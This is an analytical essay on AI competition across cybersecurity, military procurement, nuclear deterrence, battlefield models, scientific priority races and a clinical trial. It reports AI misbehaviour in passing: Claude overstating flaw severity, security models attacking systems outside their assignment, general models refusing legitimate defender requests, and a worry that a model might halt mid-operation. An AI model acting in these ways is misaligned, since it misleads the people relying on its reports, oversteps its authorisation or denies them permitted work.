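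By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws on its public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 as fixed and 4,866 more as reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the counts of fixes differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

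According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many of the company's reports repeated its own earlier ones. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is therefore probably mostly wrong to treat a jump in duplicate entries, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

The backlog is growing even on Anthropic's figures. As of May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). The share fixed has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed reports has tripled to about 4,460. At the average pace since May, about 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the current backlog.

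Much of that backlog may not need fixing, though somebody still has to read a false report before rejecting it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for all reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were minor. Claude also overstates how severe flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings of the same flaws and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

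Companies that fix their own code move much faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June, and that Firefox's team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year ago. In the same article, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warns that the flood of flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

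Attackers use only a small share of flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws has therefore also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 so far. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. That low rate might mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that most of the flaws were never much use to an attacker.

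Publishing a fix can speed up attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with an open-weight model. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases they tried, each time before users would have received the fix, but it failed against Chrome. In the formula, publication makes *A* much smaller. If *A* drops to a week, attackers win half the time when users take a week to get the update, and 22% of the time when users get it in two days. Both browsers now send out updates weekly, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

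The security expert Bruce Schneier attached the same condition to Mozilla's optimism. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. That assumption is reasonable for a browser that updates itself, but not for a program maintained by two volunteers, with thousands of users who never update.

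### Driving out an intruder

Some attacks don't need an undiscovered flaw. At one bank, criminals took over a customer's email account and tried to have $1.5 million transferred. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped the bank notice and stop the payment. Preventing this kind of fraud is a continuing contest, because a criminal with a better model would have been harder to catch, and the bank will face new attempts as both sides' models improve.

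The best evidence on intrusion comes from a simulated company network, where a model must complete 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, in seven, according to OpenAI. These results show rapid progress at completing a fixed attack, but they can't show who would win if the defender had an equally good model and changed tactics during the attack. Independent tests also found that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack organisations with strong defences.

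A defender also prepares in advance, which has the same effect in the logistic formula as a lead in capability. If *s* = 10 and the two sides are equally capable, giving up five points of capability for safety lowers an unprepared defender's chance of winning from 50% to 38%, but if the defender has made preparations worth 20 points, the chance falls only from 88% to 82%. Ordinary measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or keeping complete activity records, can therefore make up for a somewhat weaker model.

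In this contest, defenders lose the most performance to safeguards against misuse. Requests from a defender testing a network can look the same as requests from a criminal, so a model that refuses one tends to refuse the other. In an OpenAI test of advanced security requests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). A criminal who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model doesn't face these refusals. To spare defenders from them, OpenAI gives the specialised model only to people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. This keeps the safeguards in place for everyone else without limiting the defenders who most need the full model.

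Another kind of safety work, keeping a security model from attacking systems outside its assignment, makes the model more useful. A company that wants its own network tested doesn't want the model to attack someone else's. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting systems outside its assignment in 99.93% of cases, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also scored higher on a test of offensive security skills, with 48.5% against 32.1%.

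### How much time restricted release bought

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It explained in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Twelve named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic bore a delay cost because it gave up sales to everyone else. The restriction also hurt defenders outside the programme, who couldn't use the model to check their own systems. In return, attackers without access needed longer to find flaws, which made *A* larger. The programmer Simon Willison thought this was worth it and, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), took seriously the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

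The head start over a rival American lab lasted weeks at most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, and dates both to April. But OpenAI wasn't going to attack browsers, so the head start for defenders lasted until attackers could use a comparable model.

The Next Web reports that a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a supplier on the day it was announced. Most attackers had to wait for open-weight models. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for these models in cyber security, at which rate an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November. The lag is longer for complete intrusions than for narrow tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so defenders may have had more time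 against attackers who wanted a model to carry out a whole intrusion.

In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Ament and colleagues later used against Firefox. Their results don't prove that it matches Mythos Preview, because turning a published fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw. By October Anthropic had merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Four to seven months is therefore a fair estimate of the head start for finding flaws, though nobody has measured it directly.

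Rivals also held back some of their models, so Anthropic gave up less through its restraint than it might have. OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests found critical hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)), and released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights so that security partners could test it. A researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

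How much the head start helped depended on who had to fix the flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so, and a company like Mozilla could fix hundreds within weeks. Each month after May, open-source maintainers fixed about 100 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. At that pace, doubling the number of people writing fixes would have helped as much as doubling the head start. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can also help with writing fixes, but volunteers still have to check the fixes.

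From January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the time it keeps serious flaws secret to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The industry's custom is 90 days. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaws themselves. But if a maintainer needs 60 days to fix a flaw, it would be public for 30 days before the fix is ready.

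## Military uses: superiority or sufficiency

A software maker can hope to remove every flaw an attacker might use, but an army can't finish its work in this way because the enemy keeps changing its tactics and weapons. The US government treats military AI as a race, most clearly in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. In this memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the race will continue for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

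Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Hegseth lists testing and certification as possible obstacles, so the board could waive safety checks. Congress can prevent this by writing the checks into law. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill required the department to develop rules for governing AI and set up teams to assess its models.

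The memorandum also launched seven projects, which reward capability in different ways:

| Project | Purpose | Main kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with and against AI | Contest |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help to plan and manage battles | Contest |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulations for staying ahead of enemies that use AI | Contest |
| Open Arsenal | Turning intelligence into weapons within hours | Race against the enemy's next change |
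| Project Grant | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" | Disputed |
| GenAI.mil | AI models for three million staff | Mostly threshold |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work | Threshold |

All seven have six months to produce a first demonstration, and the 30-day rule applies to offices too. But the department gains little by processing travel claims with this month's model instead of last quarter's, and no enemy benefits if the department tests the new model before using it.

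Even in combat, the value of 30 days depends on how quickly the other side puts its own models to use:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

Suppose American models are three months ahead of a rival's, and the rival's army takes six months to field a new model while American forces take one. American forces would then be eight months ahead in the field, and two extra months of testing would cut that lead to six. If the rival also took only one month, the same testing would cut the American lead from three months to one. Hegseth's deadline therefore matters most if China adopts models as quickly as Anthropic fears.

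### The June directives and the dispute with Anthropic

In June President Trump signed two directives that put more weight on testing. The first, an executive order of 2 June, invites developers to let the government review their most advanced models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the scheme is voluntary but includes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency.

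The second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June. Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models "without delay" and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". He also required every system they adopt to be reliable and controllable, ordered rigorous testing, and gave Hegseth 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons.

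Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two directives as a turn towards caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the second as prioritizing fast adoption. The text supports both readings because Trump left officials to write the testing standards. Still, a Department of War board presumably can't waive an order from the president, so the January memorandum no longer determines how much testing a model needs.

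Trump also ordered that no company should be able to disable a system the military depends on, and that agencies should end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the contract rule as largely a response to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

That dispute began when the department demanded access to Claude for "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's best models aren't reliable enough and would endanger American troops and civilians. He also wrote that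 the department hadn't accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept it out of military contracts.

The courts disagree about whether Hegseth could legally blacklist Anthropic. He used two laws to do it. In August, a federal judge struck down the blacklisting under one of them (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Defense News 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear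 the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request.

Amodei and Hegseth both argue from reliability, Amodei because a weapon might attack the wrong target and Hegseth because a model might stop at the wrong moment. As far as Amodei knew in February, the two limits hadn't slowed the forces' use of Claude, so they had barely reduced military performance. They would reduce it more if autonomous weapons became good enough to make a military difference.

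The limits were much more expensive for Anthropic, which estimates its lost business in the billions. Because the department wants several suppliers, a company that accepts its terms can replace one that doesn't. A supplier can therefore face competition even when the buyer only needs a model that is good enough. A law limiting autonomous weapons would bind every supplier equally. In July the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step towards such a law.

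### When enough nuclear weapons are enough

Strategists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons long before AI. The political scientist Robert Jervis held that superiority stops mattering once each side has a secure second strike, meaning enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. In the terms used for AI, the reward has a threshold. If 50 surviving warheads are enough to deter an enemy, a country that expects 200 to survive gains almost nothing by building more, even if the enemy has 2,000.

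Matthew Kroenig, also a political scientist, directly disagrees with Jervis and chose his book's title as a reply to him, according to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF. Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a test of nerve in which each side raises the risk of war until one gives way. The side with more weapons expects to suffer less in a war, so it can tolerate more risk. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) tested this on 52 pairings of nuclear states in crises and found that the superior state was more likely to win. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

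Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get its way. They collected more than 200 "compellent threats" made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and using them as punishment would harm the state's own interests too much, though they may still deter attacks.

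The two studies could both be right, because one compares nuclear states with each other and the other compares them with non-nuclear states. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also dispute Kroenig's result. They point out in Duck of Minerva's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* that the 52 dyads come from only 20 crises, in which the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates. Several dyads from the same crisis aren't independent evidence.

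Other researchers have reanalysed both datasets and reached the opposite conclusions. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, found that winning in Kroenig's data depended most on whether a state's weapons could survive an attack, which is close to what Jervis would expect. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* describes a new analysis of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, in which the nuclear balance did matter.

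More statistics may not settle this. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps overlook how states choose which crises to enter. A state that expects to lose can give way before a crisis begins. The crises that happen are then between well-matched states, and each side wins about half of them, even if strength decided all the disputes that never became crises. A study of only crises would therefore miss most of the effect of superiority.

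Nuclear superiority may also help only some states. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives it a limited role, mainly for a state with weak conventional forces under pressure from a rival with a much smaller nuclear arsenal. Such a state often threatens to escalate as a last resort rather than because superiority has made it bold.

Jervis's threshold is better supported than Kroenig's extra benefit from superiority, because everyone in this debate accepts that a secure second strike deters an all-out attack. A nuclear power can therefore fall some way behind in AI and still be protected against conquest. That protection is also a large obstacle to anyone seeking a decisive strategic advantage. It is unclear how much the lagging power would lose in lesser disputes.

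### Whether AI could find hidden weapons

A second strike is secure only as long as the enemy can't find the weapons, so submarines hide in the ocean and mobile launchers move between forests and tunnels. AI that combined satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals might locate them. If it did, nuclear deterrence would again depend on whether each side could hide its weapons better than the other could find them.

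Suppose a country has 10 hidden launchers and needs two survivors to deter an attack. The attacker destroys every launcher it finds and finds each one independently. The table gives the chance that fewer than two survive, for this country and for one with 20 launchers:

| Chance of finding each launcher | 10 launchers | 20 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| 80% | 38% | 7% |
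| 90% | 74% | 39% |
| 95% | 91% | 74% |

Deterrence barely weakens until the attacker can find most of the launchers, and then it weakens quickly. Better AI could therefore make little difference for years and then a large one soon afterwards. But even an attacker able to find 95% of launchers would, if it faced 10 of them, have about a 9% chance of suffering the retaliation it wanted to avoid, and few governments would start a nuclear war at that risk.

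Assuming independence may overstate the defender's safety, because a new way of analysing sonar that exposed one submarine might expose the whole fleet. But the attacker has to find the launchers at nearly the same moment, and no model can recover a signal that its sensors never picked up. The defender can also use AI to plan patrols and design decoys, or it can build more launchers. In the table, a defender with 10 launchers gains as much by doubling their number as by lowering the attacker's chance of finding each one from 95% to 90%.

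If AI made it possible to find hidden nuclear weapons, a country that fell behind in AI would have reason to rush, and so would a rival hoping to exploit the change. Until then, a nuclear power has no reason to skip safety tests out of fear that a rival's slightly better models threaten its survival.

### Small leads in battle

Armies that fight below the nuclear level have no such threshold to protect them. A simple model from the First World War, by the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, helps to compare better AI with greater numbers. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still firing, and the result is

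fighting strength = quality × (number of units)²

Quality here is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose two sides have 1,000 armed drones each, and a better model makes one side's drones 10% more effective. If they fight to the end, that side wins with about 300 drones left, so the small lead decides the battle. But the other side could cancel the lead by bringing 49 more drones. If it brought 2,000 in total, the better model would have to make each drone four times as effective for the two sides to be equal.

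Drones that explode on their targets follow a simpler rule, since each can hit only once. A force that sends 1,000 drones with a 20% hit rate gets 200 hits. Raising the hit rate to 22% would add 20 hits, as would sending 100 more drones. In both cases, a small lead in AI decides a battle only if the sides are almost equal in everything else, which is rare.

Organisation can outweigh quality too. In 1940 France and its allies had about as many tanks as Germany, and some French tanks had thicker armour and stronger guns. Germany won within weeks, partly because it concentrated its tanks in divisions and coordinated their movements by radio.

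The US has the best models but still doubts its ability to use them. Hegseth proposed a new command for autonomous warfare because the military's system for buying equipment isn't keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Delaying a model by a month for safety testing matters less if the forces aren't ready to use it when it arrives.

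Targeting has similar bottlenecks. Suppose a model finds 200 targets a day and the artillery has enough shells to fire at 80. A model that finds 300 adds nothing unless some of the extra targets are more important. If the artillery had enough shells for 400, the better model would let it fire at 100 more targets a day.

In Ukraine, adaptation has mattered more than any fixed advantage. American GPS-guided shells lost much of their accuracy once Russian units learned to jam the signal. Jamming also cut the radio links of small attack drones, so Russia, and then Ukraine, began to steer some of their drones through long fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed and don't require AI.

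AI offers another way round jamming, since a drone that recognises its target can steer itself after losing contact with its pilot, when it would otherwise miss. Once a drone can reliably hit a truck this way, a more capable model adds little until the enemy disguises its trucks.

Hegseth wants to update systems faster than the enemy can adapt, and that is a better argument for speed than a small lead in model quality. If each version works for *m* weeks before the enemy counters it, and the next takes *r* weeks to arrive, the force has a working version for this share of the time:

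*m* / (*m* + *r*)

But an untested update may not work. Suppose a new version takes six weeks without thorough testing and then works on 80% of missions, or eight weeks with it and then works on 95%. Multiplying these figures by the share of time gives the share of all missions on which the system works:

| Enemy counters each version after | Without thorough testing | With thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
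| 3 weeks | 27% | 26% |
| 6 weeks | 40% | 41% |
| 26 weeks | 65% | 73% |

These inputs are invented, and a test that found fewer faults would be less useful. Still, the benefit of two weeks of good testing roughly makes up for the time it takes, even against an enemy that adapts within weeks and without counting any harm a faulty weapon does to the side using it.

### Weapons that endanger their own side

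That harm can be severe. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Mistakes like these are hard to avoid because friendly aircraft can far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly flights and 20 enemy missiles. If it mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and fires without human review, it shoots down ten friendly aircraft. A person who checks every target and catches nine mistakes in ten would reduce that to one. The check takes time and may let some missiles through, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many. But the number of friendly aircraft at risk doesn't depend on how good the enemy's AI is, so recognising them is no less important when the enemy has a better model.

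Reliability also helps against the enemy. If a drone mistakes painted sheets for tanks, the other side will use them as decoys. Making a model harder to fool therefore improves its performance. Work on controllability, which White House policy defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, can also improve performance.

An army benefits less from safety work that mainly protects enemy civilians, or countries that an accidental escalation would draw into a war. It may also underestimate a fault it hasn't seen yet. A thousand drones running the same model can all make the same mistake on the same day, while soldiers make different mistakes at different times. Hegseth wants rapid updates at every level of the forces, which would spread an undetected fault just as quickly. If a fault took two weeks to show up, giving each new model to a tenth of the units two weeks before the rest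 would limit the fault to that tenth, but the other units would fight with the previous model for two more weeks.

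## Science, medicine and administration

People often give science, medicine and office work as examples of absolute rewards because a mathematical theorem or a lung disease, unlike an enemy army, doesn't change in response to better AI. A correct proof is equally useful whoever finds it, and patients rarely care which company's AI discovered the drug that helped them. But scientists want credit, drug companies want patents, and AI companies want to show that their models are the best. These rewards favour whoever comes first, so researchers may hurry even when the public could wait.

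### What second place is worth

Scientists often assume that the first team to publish a discovery gets nearly all the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much the second team gets in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. There is only one right answer for a protein's shape, so a second paper about it mostly confirms the first.

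Structural biologists upload each finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until the paper appears. If two teams upload the same structure during that period, each has done the work without seeing the other's. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The winner was hard to predict, and famous labs sometimes lost to obscure ones, so comparing winners with losers comes fairly close to isolating the effect of publishing second.

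The losing papers got 21% fewer citations, so they still received 44% of each pair's combined citations. They were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten top journals. This difference in journals explains most of the lost citations, because losing papers got only 4% fewer than winning papers in the same journal. Scientists who lost a race also got 20% fewer citations to their later work, and those new to the field got 34% fewer.

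A lab with a good reputation gets much of the credit even when it comes second. When a well-known lab beat an unknown one, the winner received 65% of the pair's citations. When the unknown lab won, it received only 46%, leaving 54% for the well-known lab. A well-known lab is therefore better placed than an unknown rival to spend longer checking its work.

Scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what would happen to a paper they had just submitted, and compared the answers with the archive's records:

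| | Scientists' estimate | Archive's records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing afterwards | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the last gives a scientist's expected loss of citations, which is about 16% by the scientists' own estimates and 0.6% by the archive's figures. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." Someone who expects to lose 16% may refuse a month of extra checks that would seem a small sacrifice to someone who expects to lose 0.6%.

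The 3% covers only the months between submission and publication, but a rival can also finish while a team is still analysing its data. Teams that lost at this earlier stage took 1.4 years longer to upload their work than teams that lost after uploading. They spent some of that time adding structures and studying what the protein does, so they often produced something new. Hill and Stein warn that other fields may divide credit differently. A second proof of a theorem may add less than a second experimental result, which at least confirms the first.

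### What hurrying does to the work

In their other study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked at what scientists give up to be first. They began with a simple model in which a scientist can improve a project by working on it longer, but a rival may publish in the meantime. Because important projects attract more rivals, the model predicts that scientists will do their most careless work on the most important questions.

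To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how often other researchers would cite each protein structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. The archive also includes scores for each structure's precision and its fit to the experimental data, which give an objective measure of quality. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

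The important proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, in a field where the average project takes about 21 months from collecting the data to uploading the structure. These structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a typical important structure was worse than about three quarters of the unimportant ones.

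Important proteins might be harder to work on. Hill and Stein checked this by looking at government-funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained the results, the quality of these groups' work should have dropped just as much for important proteins, but it dropped less. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein described imaginary projects to researchers in several sciences and varied the amount of competition. The researchers planned to work faster and make fewer quality checks when they expected more competition.

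The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. Among projects led by the same scientist, the important ones were still about half a standard deviation lower in quality, but the difference in speed was too small to distinguish from chance.

Other teams later repaired most of the poor structures, but this usually meant repeating the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971. Two more months of work by the first team would have cost less. Some journals now promise to consider a paper for a set period after a rival has published, which makes taking the extra time less risky.

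### The race for famous problems

AI can make races in science much shorter. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million award. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The model proved that a smooth flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in finite time.

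According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working privately on closely related equations for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. By 22 August a computer had verified the first of their AI-generated proofs, and they began turning the arguments into papers that people could read.

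OpenAI started searching for a proof on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It ran about 10,000 copies of its model at once and had a proof within 88 hours. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that the search cost millions of dollars. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI replied that it hadn't looked at their data and that the two approaches appeared to differ, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

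A rival may finish while a team is still writing a readable paper. The formula for the race to fix a software flaw applies here too. If a team needs an average time *W* to write up its result and a rival needs *R* to find the same result, the team's chance of losing priority is *W* / (*W* + *R*). If writing takes three weeks, the chance is about 3% when the rival needs two years, 50% when the rival also needs three weeks, and 85% when the rival needs 88 hours. Mathematicians working on a famous problem in 2026 have better reason to fear rivals than structural biologists do, who may fear them more than they should.

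OpenAI doesn't plan to claim the $1 million, which is less than it spent. It presented the proof as evidence of how fast its systems are improving. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* describes a wider race in which AI companies try to solve the best-known open problems to show what their models can do. The theorem is an absolute reward because everyone can use it, but its value as an advertisement is relative, since customers and investors will be less impressed by the second company to prove it.

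Three days after the announcement, Tao (2026) published a protest by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. But they say that solutions used to be a sign of new insight, and they object that companies now pursue them for their own sake. They also complain that companies often rush to announce results, leaving no time to explain the new methods properly or cite the earlier work behind them. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September.

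In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics is understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. Nguyen expects that "a village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what AI produces.

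Mathematicians can indeed study a proof after its announcement, so the public may lose little understanding in the long run. Credit is harder to correct, because people remember who announced a result first. Nguyen also gives no reason why a company couldn't wait a month and publish a clear explanation with the proof. The company announces sooner because another company might announce first.

Some mathematicians want to be first for its own sake. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year and most enjoys solving hard problems before anyone else. A mathematician like this loses something when an AI solves a problem first, even if mathematics as a whole gains.

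### Waiting for a clinical trial

A new drug has to go through years of testing, however quickly AI designed it. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in the Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with AI. Phase III is normally the last stage before a company applies for approval. Rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the damage.

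The trial will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors will know which. Respiratory Therapy reports that 47 centres in China will take part and that researchers will measure how quickly patients lose lung capacity. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the 60-milligram daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. The new trial will test whether such a gain lasts and whether it holds in a larger group. The result won't depend on whether a rival company has better AI.

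In July Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) gave the company's expected dates for the later stages:

| Stage | Date | Months after first dose |
|---|---|---|
| First dose | September 2026 | 0 |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 | 26 |
| First results | December 2029 | 39 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 | 42 |
| Approval, if all goes well | September 2030 | 48 |

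If Insilico had spent three more weeks on the AI's safety before starting, for example to stop people from using it to design poisons, that would have added about 1.4% to the four years. Finding patients takes much longer. The schedule allows for about 12 new patients a month, or one at each centre every four months. Recruiting 10% faster would shorten the trial by more than two months, which would more than make up for the three weeks.

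Those three weeks would still matter to patients who don't have long to live. But safety work on the AI can often continue during the trial, because the trial tests a molecule that the AI has already designed. Insilico could then improve the AI's safeguards for years without delaying rentosertib.

Some checks also save time by preventing failures. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of success, each attempt takes 48 months, and a company that fails starts again with another drug. The company needs 96 months on average to get one drug approved. If adding three weeks of checks on the AI's predictions to each attempt raised the chance of success to 51%, the average would fall slightly.

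The company is in more of a hurry than this suggests. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, so once a company has applied, it can lose a month of exclusive sales for each month of delay. A rival could also bring out a better drug for the same disease. These are good commercial reasons for speed, but they apply just as much to delays from slow recruitment as to delays from AI safety.

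### Office work

Administration, unlike science, has no prizes for being first. In late 2024 the British government gave about 20,000 civil servants three months' use of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for writing and summarising documents. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. People aren't very good at estimating their own time savings, and the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own trial that Copilot had made staff more productive. But whatever the gain was, it came from models that are now two years old, and it didn't depend on which models other governments were using.

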